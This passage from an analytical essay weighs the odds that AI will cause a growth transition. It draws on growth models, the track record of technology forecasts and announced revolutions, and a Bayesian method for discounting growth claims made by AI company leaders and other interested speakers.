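Other models show the same dependence on speed. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, but growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of them. In Korinek and colleagues' work, growth reaches 15 percent by 2030 only if AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

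### Even odds by 2100

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. The arguments are the research loop, the rapid growth of a machine workforce, and the one-off gain from automating most tasks quickly. The objections include regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and a preference for things made by people. They conclude that none of the nine rules out explosive growth, and that widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by the end of the century.

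They judge regulation unlikely to prevent it. Their historical example is Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. But those laws were meant to keep a technology from foreigners while British firms used it freely. Rules that require a doctor or a judge to make a decision restrict use at home, where they are easier to enforce, and could keep a few essential tasks slow for a long time.

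Even odds are high compared with earlier work. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30 percent chance if people develop sufficiently advanced AI, while their own figure is unconditional. They also warn against putting much confidence in it, because the growth models have never been tested in circumstances like these. No calculation in the review produces the 50 percent, so I would treat it as two well-informed people's judgment of the arguments in 2023.

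### Moll and Imas's five conditions

In September 2026 two economists set out the case against rapid growth in terms that most believers in AI could accept. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI's abilities are growing explosively, and that a textbook model with innocent-looking numbers can produce explosive growth. They still think growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

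- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of moving their money to things that still need human company, messy manual work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

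The second condition repeats Baumol's point. The third is newer in this debate. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Consumers would then buy a smaller share, and companies that develop AI might earn too little to keep going. A post on Imas's blog, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, discusses whether demand could collapse because the people who lose their wages also buy the products. None of the published forecasts of AI-driven growth it considers is negative.

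The five conditions may be easier to meet together than they sound, because they are not independent. AI that can automate the whole economy quickly can probably automate research as well. If the conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, all five would hold 17 percent of the time. The fifth may not be necessary, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's model cheap machine workers produce explosive growth with no improvement in technology. The first two conditions matter most. They are also the hardest to meet within 15 years, because many jobs involve physical work, and people may go on wanting a human teacher or nurse.

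Moll and Imas recommend estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Someone who answers "twice as rich" has predicted growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This exercise helps identify forecasters who have not thought about what their growth rate implies. It is less useful for deciding what is possible, because nobody in 1700 would have expected modern incomes.

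Moll has also made a bet with the philosopher William MacAskill, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person after inflation is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Three other people, not including Imas, have made bets on the same terms, bringing the total stakes to $60,000 on MacAskill's side and $240,000 on Moll's.

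At odds of 4 to 1, Moll gains on average if the chance of such a year is below 20 percent, so the bet shows that he is willing to risk money on his view, but not that he thinks the chance is tiny. MacAskill also has only about seven years to win, half the longer period that Moll and Imas discuss. A dollar would probably be worth less to MacAskill in a much richer world, so his side of the bet may reflect a belief that the chance is well above 20 percent. One year of 15 percent growth would settle the bet without showing that growth had risen for good.

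### The same test on electricity and the internet

An argument that AI will cause a growth transition is useless as evidence if it would have predicted one from every famous invention. Electricity and the internet are good test cases for such an argument, because both spread almost everywhere and neither raised long-run growth.

Electric motors made factory workers much more productive, but each factory still needed workers. An owner who doubled the number of motors and hired nobody would have run into the same diminishing returns as the economy with capital of 600. The internet made it almost free to copy and send information, but people still had to write software, deliver parcels and see patients, and scientists who could share results instantly still had to do the research. Labour remained the scarce input in both cases, so a forecaster using this test would have expected growth to rise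 while the technology spread, but not to accelerate permanently.

| Technology | Limit on growth | What the technology did to it | Effect to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Land | Raised it many times over | Faster growth while there is land to fill or yields keep rising |
| Industry | Land | Largely removed it | A lasting rise in growth |
| Electricity | Labour | Made workers more productive | A temporary boost |
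| Internet | Labour | Made workers more productive | A temporary boost |
| AI that does many tasks | Labour | Makes workers more productive | A boost, possibly very large |
| AI that does nearly all tasks | Labour | Removes it | A lasting rise in growth |

The test is easier to apply in hindsight, because a technology can remove a real limit without removing the one that is holding back the whole economy. An enthusiast could have correctly said in 1900 that electricity removed the limit on where people could use power, or in 1999 that the internet removed distance as a limit on communication, without identifying the input that was restricting overall growth. Income shares provide one check. When an economy stops depending on an input, the owners of that input should receive a smaller share of total income. English landowners gained less from industrial growth than they would have under the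 old conditions, while American workers kept a fairly stable share of income for most of the twentieth century, even as electricity and early computers spread.

For AI, labour's share of income is therefore a better sign than the number of tasks AI can do. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines do almost every task, but labour keeps two-thirds of income and growth stays at 2 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 as growth reaches 15 percent. Labour's actual share has not fallen much so far in the 2020s.

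The mechanism justifies a higher probability than the 8 percent for an ordinary general-purpose technology, but only to the extent that AI is likely to end up doing nearly all work. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that happening this century, and a 50 percent chance that a growth transition would follow, since slow automation, scarce materials and regulation could hold growth back. The chance of a transition through AI is then 25 percent. Someone who thinks AI will always leave a tenth of essential work to people should put the chance lower, unless they also expect the other nine-tenths to be automated within a couple of decades.

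## Counting how often announced revolutions arrived

Economists drew up the list of 24 general-purpose technologies in hindsight, so it leaves out the failures. A fairer reference class is every technology that people publicly announced as a revolution while it was new.

### What became of the promises

Some announced revolutions never worked as promised. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. One was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. The American government began testing this in 1961 but gave up after 27 tests, partly because of radioactive contamination. Another was human hibernation for months or years, which nobody has achieved.

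Supersonic passenger flight worked but never became common. In the 1960s American officials expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Concorde entered service in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but it used a lot of fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over land. Only 14 flew for airlines, and the last retired in 2003.

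Nuclear power worked, but cost far more than its supporters expected. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Reactors now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Their fuel is cheap, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant. American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates.

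British railways mattered greatly, but many early investors lost money. In 1846, near the height of the boom, Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new line, and companies never built a good part of it. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Steam and railways made their largest contribution to British growth over the next twenty years, so share prices in 1850 were a poor guide to the railways' economic importance.

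Recent cases are harder to classify. Don and Alex Tapscott published *Blockchain Revolution* in 2016, and the following year Australia's stock exchange announced that it would move its settlement system to blockchain. It abandoned the project in 2022 and wrote off about 250 million Australian dollars. Blockchains run cryptocurrencies, which people trade on a large scale, but they have not replaced the existing financial system. In 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped that the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds, would reach a billion people within a decade. The division building it lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024. Most people would already call the metaverse a failure, though the ten years do not end until 2031.

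People have also underrated technologies. A computer salesman later recalled that around 1951 the mathematician Douglas Hartree told him three machines could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. Newspapers at the time were calling computers "electronic brains", so whether computers count as an announced revolution depends on whose announcements are included.

### Forty breakthroughs from one magazine

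A forecaster can avoid hand-picking cases by taking every technology on a list drawn up in advance. Each year MIT's magazine *Technology Review* names ten technologies that it expects to have a profound impact on the economy. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked up sales, mostly for 2015, of the 40 technologies the magazine named in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Seven, such as "untangling code", were too vague to have a measurable market.

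| Yearly sales | Technologies that passed | Share of the 33 with data | Share of all 40, if the vague ones count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 12 | 36% | 30% |
| $10 billion | 4 | 12% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 1 | 3% | 2.5% |

Nanotechnologies such as nano solar cells, nanowires and quantum wires were among the 14 technologies with sales below $100 million. The editors also failed to name smartphones, cloud computing and six other technologies whose sales had passed $10 billion by 2015. They had named four of the 12 technologies that Funk found above $10 billion, and the true share they named is probably lower because he did not look for every technology they missed.

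The result also depends on the year of the count. Natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT, was on the 2001 list and had sales of $1 billion to $5 billion in Funk's data. Its sales would easily pass $10 billion today, which would raise the middle row from four to five. Funk left out "universal translation" from the 2004 list because it was too vague, yet software now translates between most major languages.

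### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Other researchers have scored long-range forecasts, most of them less dramatic than a promised revolution. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?" On average, the experts rated about 45 percent as at least "a good prediction" that had come true. The figure was about 80 percent for computers and communication and below about half in other fields. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its falling costs and rising power were already visible in 1967. The economist John Kay adds that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

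Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) thinks they meant a success rate of at least 90 percent, because they gave odds of up to five to one, or 83 percent, to a separate list of "less likely" innovations and so must have thought the main list more likely.

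Three other studies used larger or more varied sets of forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted date. It allowed an error of 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports and could check 435 of them.

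Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a more generous standard. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer, and had ten US Army scientists assess them. A forecast counted as fully correct if a tested system existed anywhere in the developed world, even if no army had adopted it.

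| Study | Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | 37% |
| Mullins | 91 on the economy, 10 or more years ahead | About 18% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | 76%, with partial credit |

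Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent probably comes from the scoring rules. Concorde would count as a complete success by Kott and Perconti's standard. The forecasters they assessed also did better on information technology (87 percent) than on weapons, vehicles and armour (65 percent), which matches Albright's result and is mildly encouraging for forecasts about AI.

The evidence is less clear on whether forecasts get worse with distance. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop in accuracy beyond ten years, but Mullins found success rates of 34 percent at ten years and 36 percent beyond twenty. The scoring rule favours distant forecasts, since it allows an error of nine years either way at a distance of thirty. In Mullins's sample, the forecasting method mattered more than distance. Forecasts that extended measured trends were right 48 percent of the time, and those based on expert opinion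 16 percent. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute, and some of that report's forecasts were hard to score. One predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka, a weapon of that kind, dates from 1942.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same. An event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast, so these comparisons leave out the worst cases of optimism. The findings therefore don't necessarily contradict the common view that enthusiasts expect everything too soon.

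*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. For a claim about growth, the low accuracy of economic forecasts matters most, because someone could be right that AI will do most office work and still be wrong about how that will affect output.

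### Predictions about AI

Forecasters have also predicted human-level AI too early. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when it would arrive, going back to 1950, and reduced each to a single date. In 34 of them, the date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction. A date in that range is near enough to attract interest, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. For 15 of the 95, the date had already passed.

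Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they mistook a spreadsheet column on how people had reached their predictions for one on who was an expert. They accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54 percent of those by researchers working on general AI put strong AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ.

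The 15 failures are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction that had come due was bound to be wrong, as it would be for any invention not yet built. The failures do justify wide margins on any predicted date. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that published predictions tend to give dates that are too early, partly because optimists are more likely to enter the field, but are still fairly informative.

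### Does disappointment come before success?

People who defend a disappointing technology often point to the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this model, a new technology meets excessive enthusiasm, then excessive disappointment, and then gradually comes into practical use. If most technologies followed the curve, disappointment would be a reason for optimism.

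Most technologies do not seem to follow Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations peak, fall and recover. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies with the firm's reports. They propose keeping the idea that expectations can move this way, but studying it within other models of how technologies develop. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and found that their hype patterns varied a lot.

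The Economist estimated from Gartner's data that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full cycle, from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Many others spread without a slump. By the same estimate, six in ten of those that do slump never recover, so a slump is a mildly bad sign.

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), an article by the investor Michael Mullany in Machine Learning Times, describes the very different fates of technologies from the first hype cycle. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that nobody remarks on it. Emergent computing disappeared from view. Speech recognition seemed almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

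### Why there is no single success rate

Nobody has a complete list of announced revolutions, so none of these figures is the share that arrived. People remember railways and nuclear power, but few remember emergent computing, so any list drawn up from memory overstates the success rate. A list of famous blunders understates it.

Announcements also rarely define "revolutionary" or give a date. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the record of long-range forecasts and concluded that it was hard to learn much from it. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a good score might only mean that the questions were easy.

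The programmer Dan Luu found the same problem when he scored the predictions of well-known futurists. The economist Bryan Caplan's were all correct, mostly because they were very conservative, while most of Alvin Toffler's were too vague to score.

The share of claims that come true can depend heavily on which ones are counted. Suppose people make 10 large claims, each that a technology will transform the economy, and 90 minor ones, such as that a new battery will last longer.

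| Claims counted | Technology came into use | Technology transformed the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 large claims | 6 (60%) | 1 (10%) |
| 90 minor claims | 81 (90%) | 0 (0%) |
| All 100 | 87 (87%) | 1 (1%) |

Including the minor claims raises the success rate if success means coming into use, but cuts it to a tenth if success means transforming the economy. An enthusiast and a sceptic could each support their view with a correct figure from this table. Real lists can be much longer. Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* puts the number of innovations the firm tracks at over 1,900. If ten of those transformed the economy, the success rate would be about half a percent.

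### Using the record for AI

If success means causing a growth transition, probably no announced revolution has succeeded. Nobody announced farming, and leading economists who lived through early industrialisation, such as David Ricardo, expected growth to stop eventually. None of the 33 technologies in Funk's data has caused a transition. But even if each had a 9 percent chance of causing one, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none did. The record is therefore narrowly compatible with the 8 percent starting probability for a general-purpose technology.

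The record is more useful for the earlier question of whether a new technology will become important at all. In Funk's data, 12 percent of announced breakthroughs passed $10 billion in annual sales. If we count those as important and suppose that 8 percent of important technologies cause a growth transition, a newly announced breakthrough has about a 1 percent chance of causing one. This estimate is generous, because a technology can sell $10 billion a year without being general-purpose.

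That 1 percent is too low for AI, which is already widely used and has passed the stage at which hibernation and nano solar cells failed. The 8 percent is a better starting point, before allowing for how AI might affect the need for labour. Nuclear power is a more relevant warning than the technologies that never worked, because it also passed the early stage. Its supporters were right that reactors would supply electricity on a large scale, but wrong about the cost, on which the promised change in the economy depended.

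## Discounting claims by people who gain from exaggeration

Lewis Strauss, who promised electricity "too cheap to meter", ran the government agency that promoted nuclear power. His promise was an interested claim, which is a claim about a technology by someone who gains if others believe it. Many of the boldest predictions about AI and growth come from people in a similar position. Their predictions are still some evidence, and a forecaster can estimate how much.

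### How overstatement arises

Some people exaggerate on purpose. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) defines strategic misrepresentation as deliberately and systematically distorting information to get something, such as money or approval. Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

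Other people exaggerate because they face no penalty for it. Economists call such claims cheap talk. An executive who predicts 15 percent growth by 2035 gets publicity now, and few people will check in 2035. Sounding sure can also bring in customers. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whom Flyvbjerg cites, points out that financial analysts need to be overconfident, because otherwise few people would buy their advice.

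A field can also end up with a high share of believers without anyone exaggerating. Suppose 10 percent of engineers expect AI to transform the economy within ten years, and those engineers are nine times as likely as the rest to join AI companies. Half of the engineers at those companies will then hold that belief, even if they had no better evidence than the engineers who didn't join.

People can also exaggerate without meaning to, by generalising from unusual surroundings. Research described by Rice Business, a business school, found that managers whose companies had just reported strong or volatile earnings were more likely to assume that the trend would continue, even when the data did not support it. AI companies are very unusual workplaces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working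 six hours for every hour its employees worked. Someone who sees that every day could easily expect AI to change hospitals and building sites sooner than it will.

Moll and Imas think this kind of extrapolation is the main reason for unrealistic growth forecasts, ahead of wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant growth models. An insider who generalises from Anthropic's speed should also take into account a bottleneck there. Wilmers and colleagues found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

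### Forecasts by project promoters

The best evidence on forecasts by people who stand to gain from them comes from transport. In *Survival of the Unfittest*, Flyvbjerg (2013) compared the budgeted and actual costs of 258 projects in 20 countries. Nine out of ten went over budget, and cost estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. After adjusting for inflation, railways cost on average 44.7 percent more than planned, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. In a set of 208 projects with traffic forecasts, railways carried 51.4 percent fewer passengers than forecast.

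The company that built the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80 percent over budget, and revenues were half the forecast.

Flyvbjerg argues that honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as forecasters gain experience. Road traffic forecasts are too low about as often as they are too high. But forecasters overestimated traffic for nine out of ten rail projects, and their forecasts did not become more accurate despite decades of better data and methods. He concludes that many promoters mislead deliberately.

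Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had attributed the same overruns to honest optimism. In 2003 they objected that experts do not necessarily learn from their own or other people's mistakes. Kahneman and Flyvbjerg later agreed that honest optimism and deliberate distortion both cause overruns, and that distortion matters more as the money involved and the political pressure increase.

Choosing the project with the best forecast can produce overruns even without optimism or deceit. Suppose five towns compete for one rail grant, and each line would cost $100 million. The towns' honest estimates are $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. The government picks the lowest, and that line goes 25 percent over budget, although the five estimates were right on average. Technologies compete for investors in much the same way, so the ones that attract the most money are often those whose prospects people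 have overestimated most.

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg proposes ignoring the promoter's reasons and forecasting from a reference class of finished projects, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether the promoter is lying or just hopeful. In his larger set of 2,062 projects, railways cost 1.40 times their estimates on average and delivered 0.66 times the expected benefits. If a promoter promises a $1 billion line that will carry 100,000 passengers a day, the corrected forecast is $1.4 billion and 66,000 passengers, which raises the cost per daily passenger from $10,000 to about $21,000.

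NASA made a similar correction to the budget for the Moon landings. Its engineers first estimated $10 billion, then raised that to $13 billion after their managers told them they had assumed everything would work. The managers then asked Congress for $20 billion, and the programme came in on budget.

This remedy works less well for AI. Flyvbjerg could look up hundreds of finished railways, but there have been only two growth transitions. Nobody has a set of growth forecasts by people selling new technologies to compare with the results, so a forecaster has to estimate how often promoters would announce a revolution whether or not one was coming.

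### Calculating the discount

Suppose that 5 percent of the technologies in some group bring about a growth transition, and that promoters announce a revolution for 95 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest. Out of 2,000 technologies, 100 bring about a transition and 1,900 do not. Promoters announce a revolution for 95 of the 100 and 1,140 of the 1,900, so only 95 of the 1,235 announced revolutions are real. The probability that a technology will bring about a transition therefore rises from 5 percent to about 8 percent when promoters announce a revolution.

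Multiplying the odds by the ratio of those two rates, as Bayes' rule requires, gives the same result:

odds after the claim = (5/95) × (95/60) = 0.083, or about 8 percent.

Suppose a disinterested assessor announces a revolution 70 percent of the time when it is real and 10 percent of the time when it is not. The assessor then announces 70 of the 100 real revolutions and 190 of the 1,900 others, so 27 percent of the announcements are correct. The assessor misses more real revolutions than the promoters do but raises far fewer false alarms, so an announcement from the assessor is much stronger evidence that a revolution is real.

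The table adds a sceptic with the opposite interest, such as the owner of a business that AI would replace. It also shows the probability when each of them says there will be no revolution.

| Speaker | Announces a revolution when it is real | Announces one when it is not | 5% becomes, if the speaker announces one | 5% becomes, if the speaker denies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.7% |
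| Disinterested assessor | 70% | 10% | 27% | 1.7% |
| Interested sceptic | 40% | 5% | 30% | 3.2% |

People are most informative when they speak against their own interest. When a promoter admits that a product will not change growth, that lowers the estimate more than the same statement from a disinterested assessor. When a sceptic concedes that the product will change growth, that raises the estimate slightly more than if the assessor had said so.

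Agreement among promoters is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that sell the same technology have the same incentives and much of the same evidence. If ten promoters had reached their views independently, their claims together would raise a 5 percent probability to 84 percent. Because their views are not independent, the tenth claim adds little to the first.

The rates in the table are guesses, and the promoters' false-alarm rate affects the result most. If promoters predict a revolution for 90 percent of the technologies that don't produce one, their claim raises the estimate only from 5 to 5.3 percent. If they do so for only 30 percent, the estimate rises to 14 percent. If the starting estimate is instead the 8 percent for a general-purpose technology, the promoters' claim would raise it to 12 percent at the table's rates.

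### AI leaders' growth claims

Moll and Imas collected several predictions of very fast growth from people who work on AI or invest in it. The table adds one that Demis Hassabis made to the Guardian in 2025.

| Speaker | Claim | What the speaker stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year | A higher value for the company and more customers |
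| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | The decade ahead could see growth of 30% a year and beyond | Returns for the AI investment fund he runs |
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | People should expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s | The success of his employer |
| Elon Musk | Endorsed Douglas's prediction | Sales and share prices at his AI and robotics companies |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe ten times faster | Sales and standing for Google's AI |

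Some of these claims are too vague to test. Douglas's words could mean that the economy will double every year, as Moll and Imas read them, or that it will double twice over the decade. The first is growth of 100 percent a year, and the second is only about 15 percent. Hassabis did not say what would be ten times bigger. If he meant the rise in British growth per person, ten times that would be 9.5 percentage points, but he may have meant something broader than output.

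*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. If optimism about AI raised its value by 1 percent, its shareholders would gain $10 billion. According to its *Announcements* page, the company filed for a share sale and began its roadshow, a tour to present itself to investors, on 10 November 2026. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, but an executive who overestimates economic growth in an interview risks little more than embarrassment.

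Anthropic's economists present a wider range of growth rates than its chief executive, Amodei. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts their three scenarios for American output up to January 2030. The figures imply average growth of 2.4 percent a year in the modest scenario, 4.1 percent in the substantial one and 9.4 percent in the extreme one, compared with 2.0 percent without AI. Growth reaches Amodei's range only towards the end of the extreme scenario. He said only that AI "could" have this effect, which is consistent with their scenarios, but someone who hears only his figure learns about one of the three.

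### Insiders, outside experts and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, gives further details.

| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
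| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| American growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Neither group forecast growth directly. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into the model behind Anthropic's three scenarios and calculated the resulting growth. Even the public's 5.4 percent is higher than the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, so the model may produce fast growth even from fairly ordinary expectations. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent of the public answered "don't know", an option staff did not have, and the calculations leave those answers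 out.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. They also saw much the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. Differing beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between their growth forecasts. This fits honest extrapolation better than deliberate exaggeration, since people who see tasks finished in a quarter of the time have reason to expect large effects. But the survey cannot rule out selection, because people who already expected AI to advance quickly were probably keener to work at Anthropic.

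The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts (some from industry), members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent.

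The panel forecast AI's long-run importance again in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 8 on Silver's scale, the level of electricity, by 2040. They gave level 9, the level of agriculture, a 24 percent chance and level 10 an 11 percent chance. Superforecasters gave nearly the same figures, while the public expected less. Silver also puts the printing press at level 9, so these are not forecasts of a growth transition.

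The same experts gave 2050 as their median date for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives this century. More than half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do most of their own work by 2030. Part of that gap exists because the two groups were asked different questions. AI could take over most tasks at a software company long before it could do every office job in the economy.

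### Reasons to discount less

A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. In the calculation above, the promoters' announcement still raised the probability slightly. It would be a mistake for a forecaster to go below 5 percent because promoters are enthusiastic, unless promoters are more likely to announce false revolutions than real ones. When a speaker also gives an argument, other people can judge it on its merits. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu's growth equations produce the same result whoever uses them.

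Insiders also see AI systems before the public does, which should help them tell real revolutions from false ones. If this private knowledge halved their false-alarm rate from 60 to 30 percent, their claim would raise a 5 percent probability of a revolution to 14 percent instead of 8. But an unreleased model can show only what AI can do, and growth also depends on how quickly hospitals adopt it and what people spend their money on.

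Outside forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance, which insiders are better placed to judge. In Murphy and colleagues' report, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, or about 6 percent a year if spread evenly. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, within a year of the report.

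Forecasts of the length of tasks AI could handle were also too low. In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The testing organisation METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Experts and superforecasters had already raised their estimates of AI's importance since the previous summer. If outsiders keep revising upward, their current estimates are probably still too low, though the error could be much smaller for growth than for capabilities.

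Some people gain from understating a technology's effects. A publisher or law firm that AI might replace would like its investors to stay calm, and an economist who has predicted small effects for years has a reputation to protect. An AI company may tell investors that its product will transform the economy, then tell legislators that it is ordinary software because it wants light regulation. A forecaster should therefore ask what the speaker wanted from that audience.

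Warnings are harder to interpret. A company that says its technology could be catastrophic may lose customers and invite regulation, which suggests the warning is sincere. But the warning also implies to investors that the technology is extremely powerful, and strict rules can hurt small rivals more than a rich company. Nolan describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and later reached a value of $1 trillion, so its warnings evidently did not deter investors.

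### Evidence that deserves more weight

A claim is more credible if the speaker would lose something by being wrong or insincere. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares.) His refusal was much stronger evidence of sincerity than an interview would have been.

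Sincere people can still be wrong. Flyvbjerg describes how Geoffrey Faber was so sure of his new London publishing house in the 1920s that he staked his own money on it, along with his mother's and some friends'. A year later the firm was nearly bankrupt, and Faber wrote in his diary that he found his earlier confidence hard to justify. A costly action therefore guards against strategic misrepresentation and cheap talk, but not against selection or honest extrapolation. It is also a weaker signal when the money is someone else's, as when a company builds data centres with borrowed funds.

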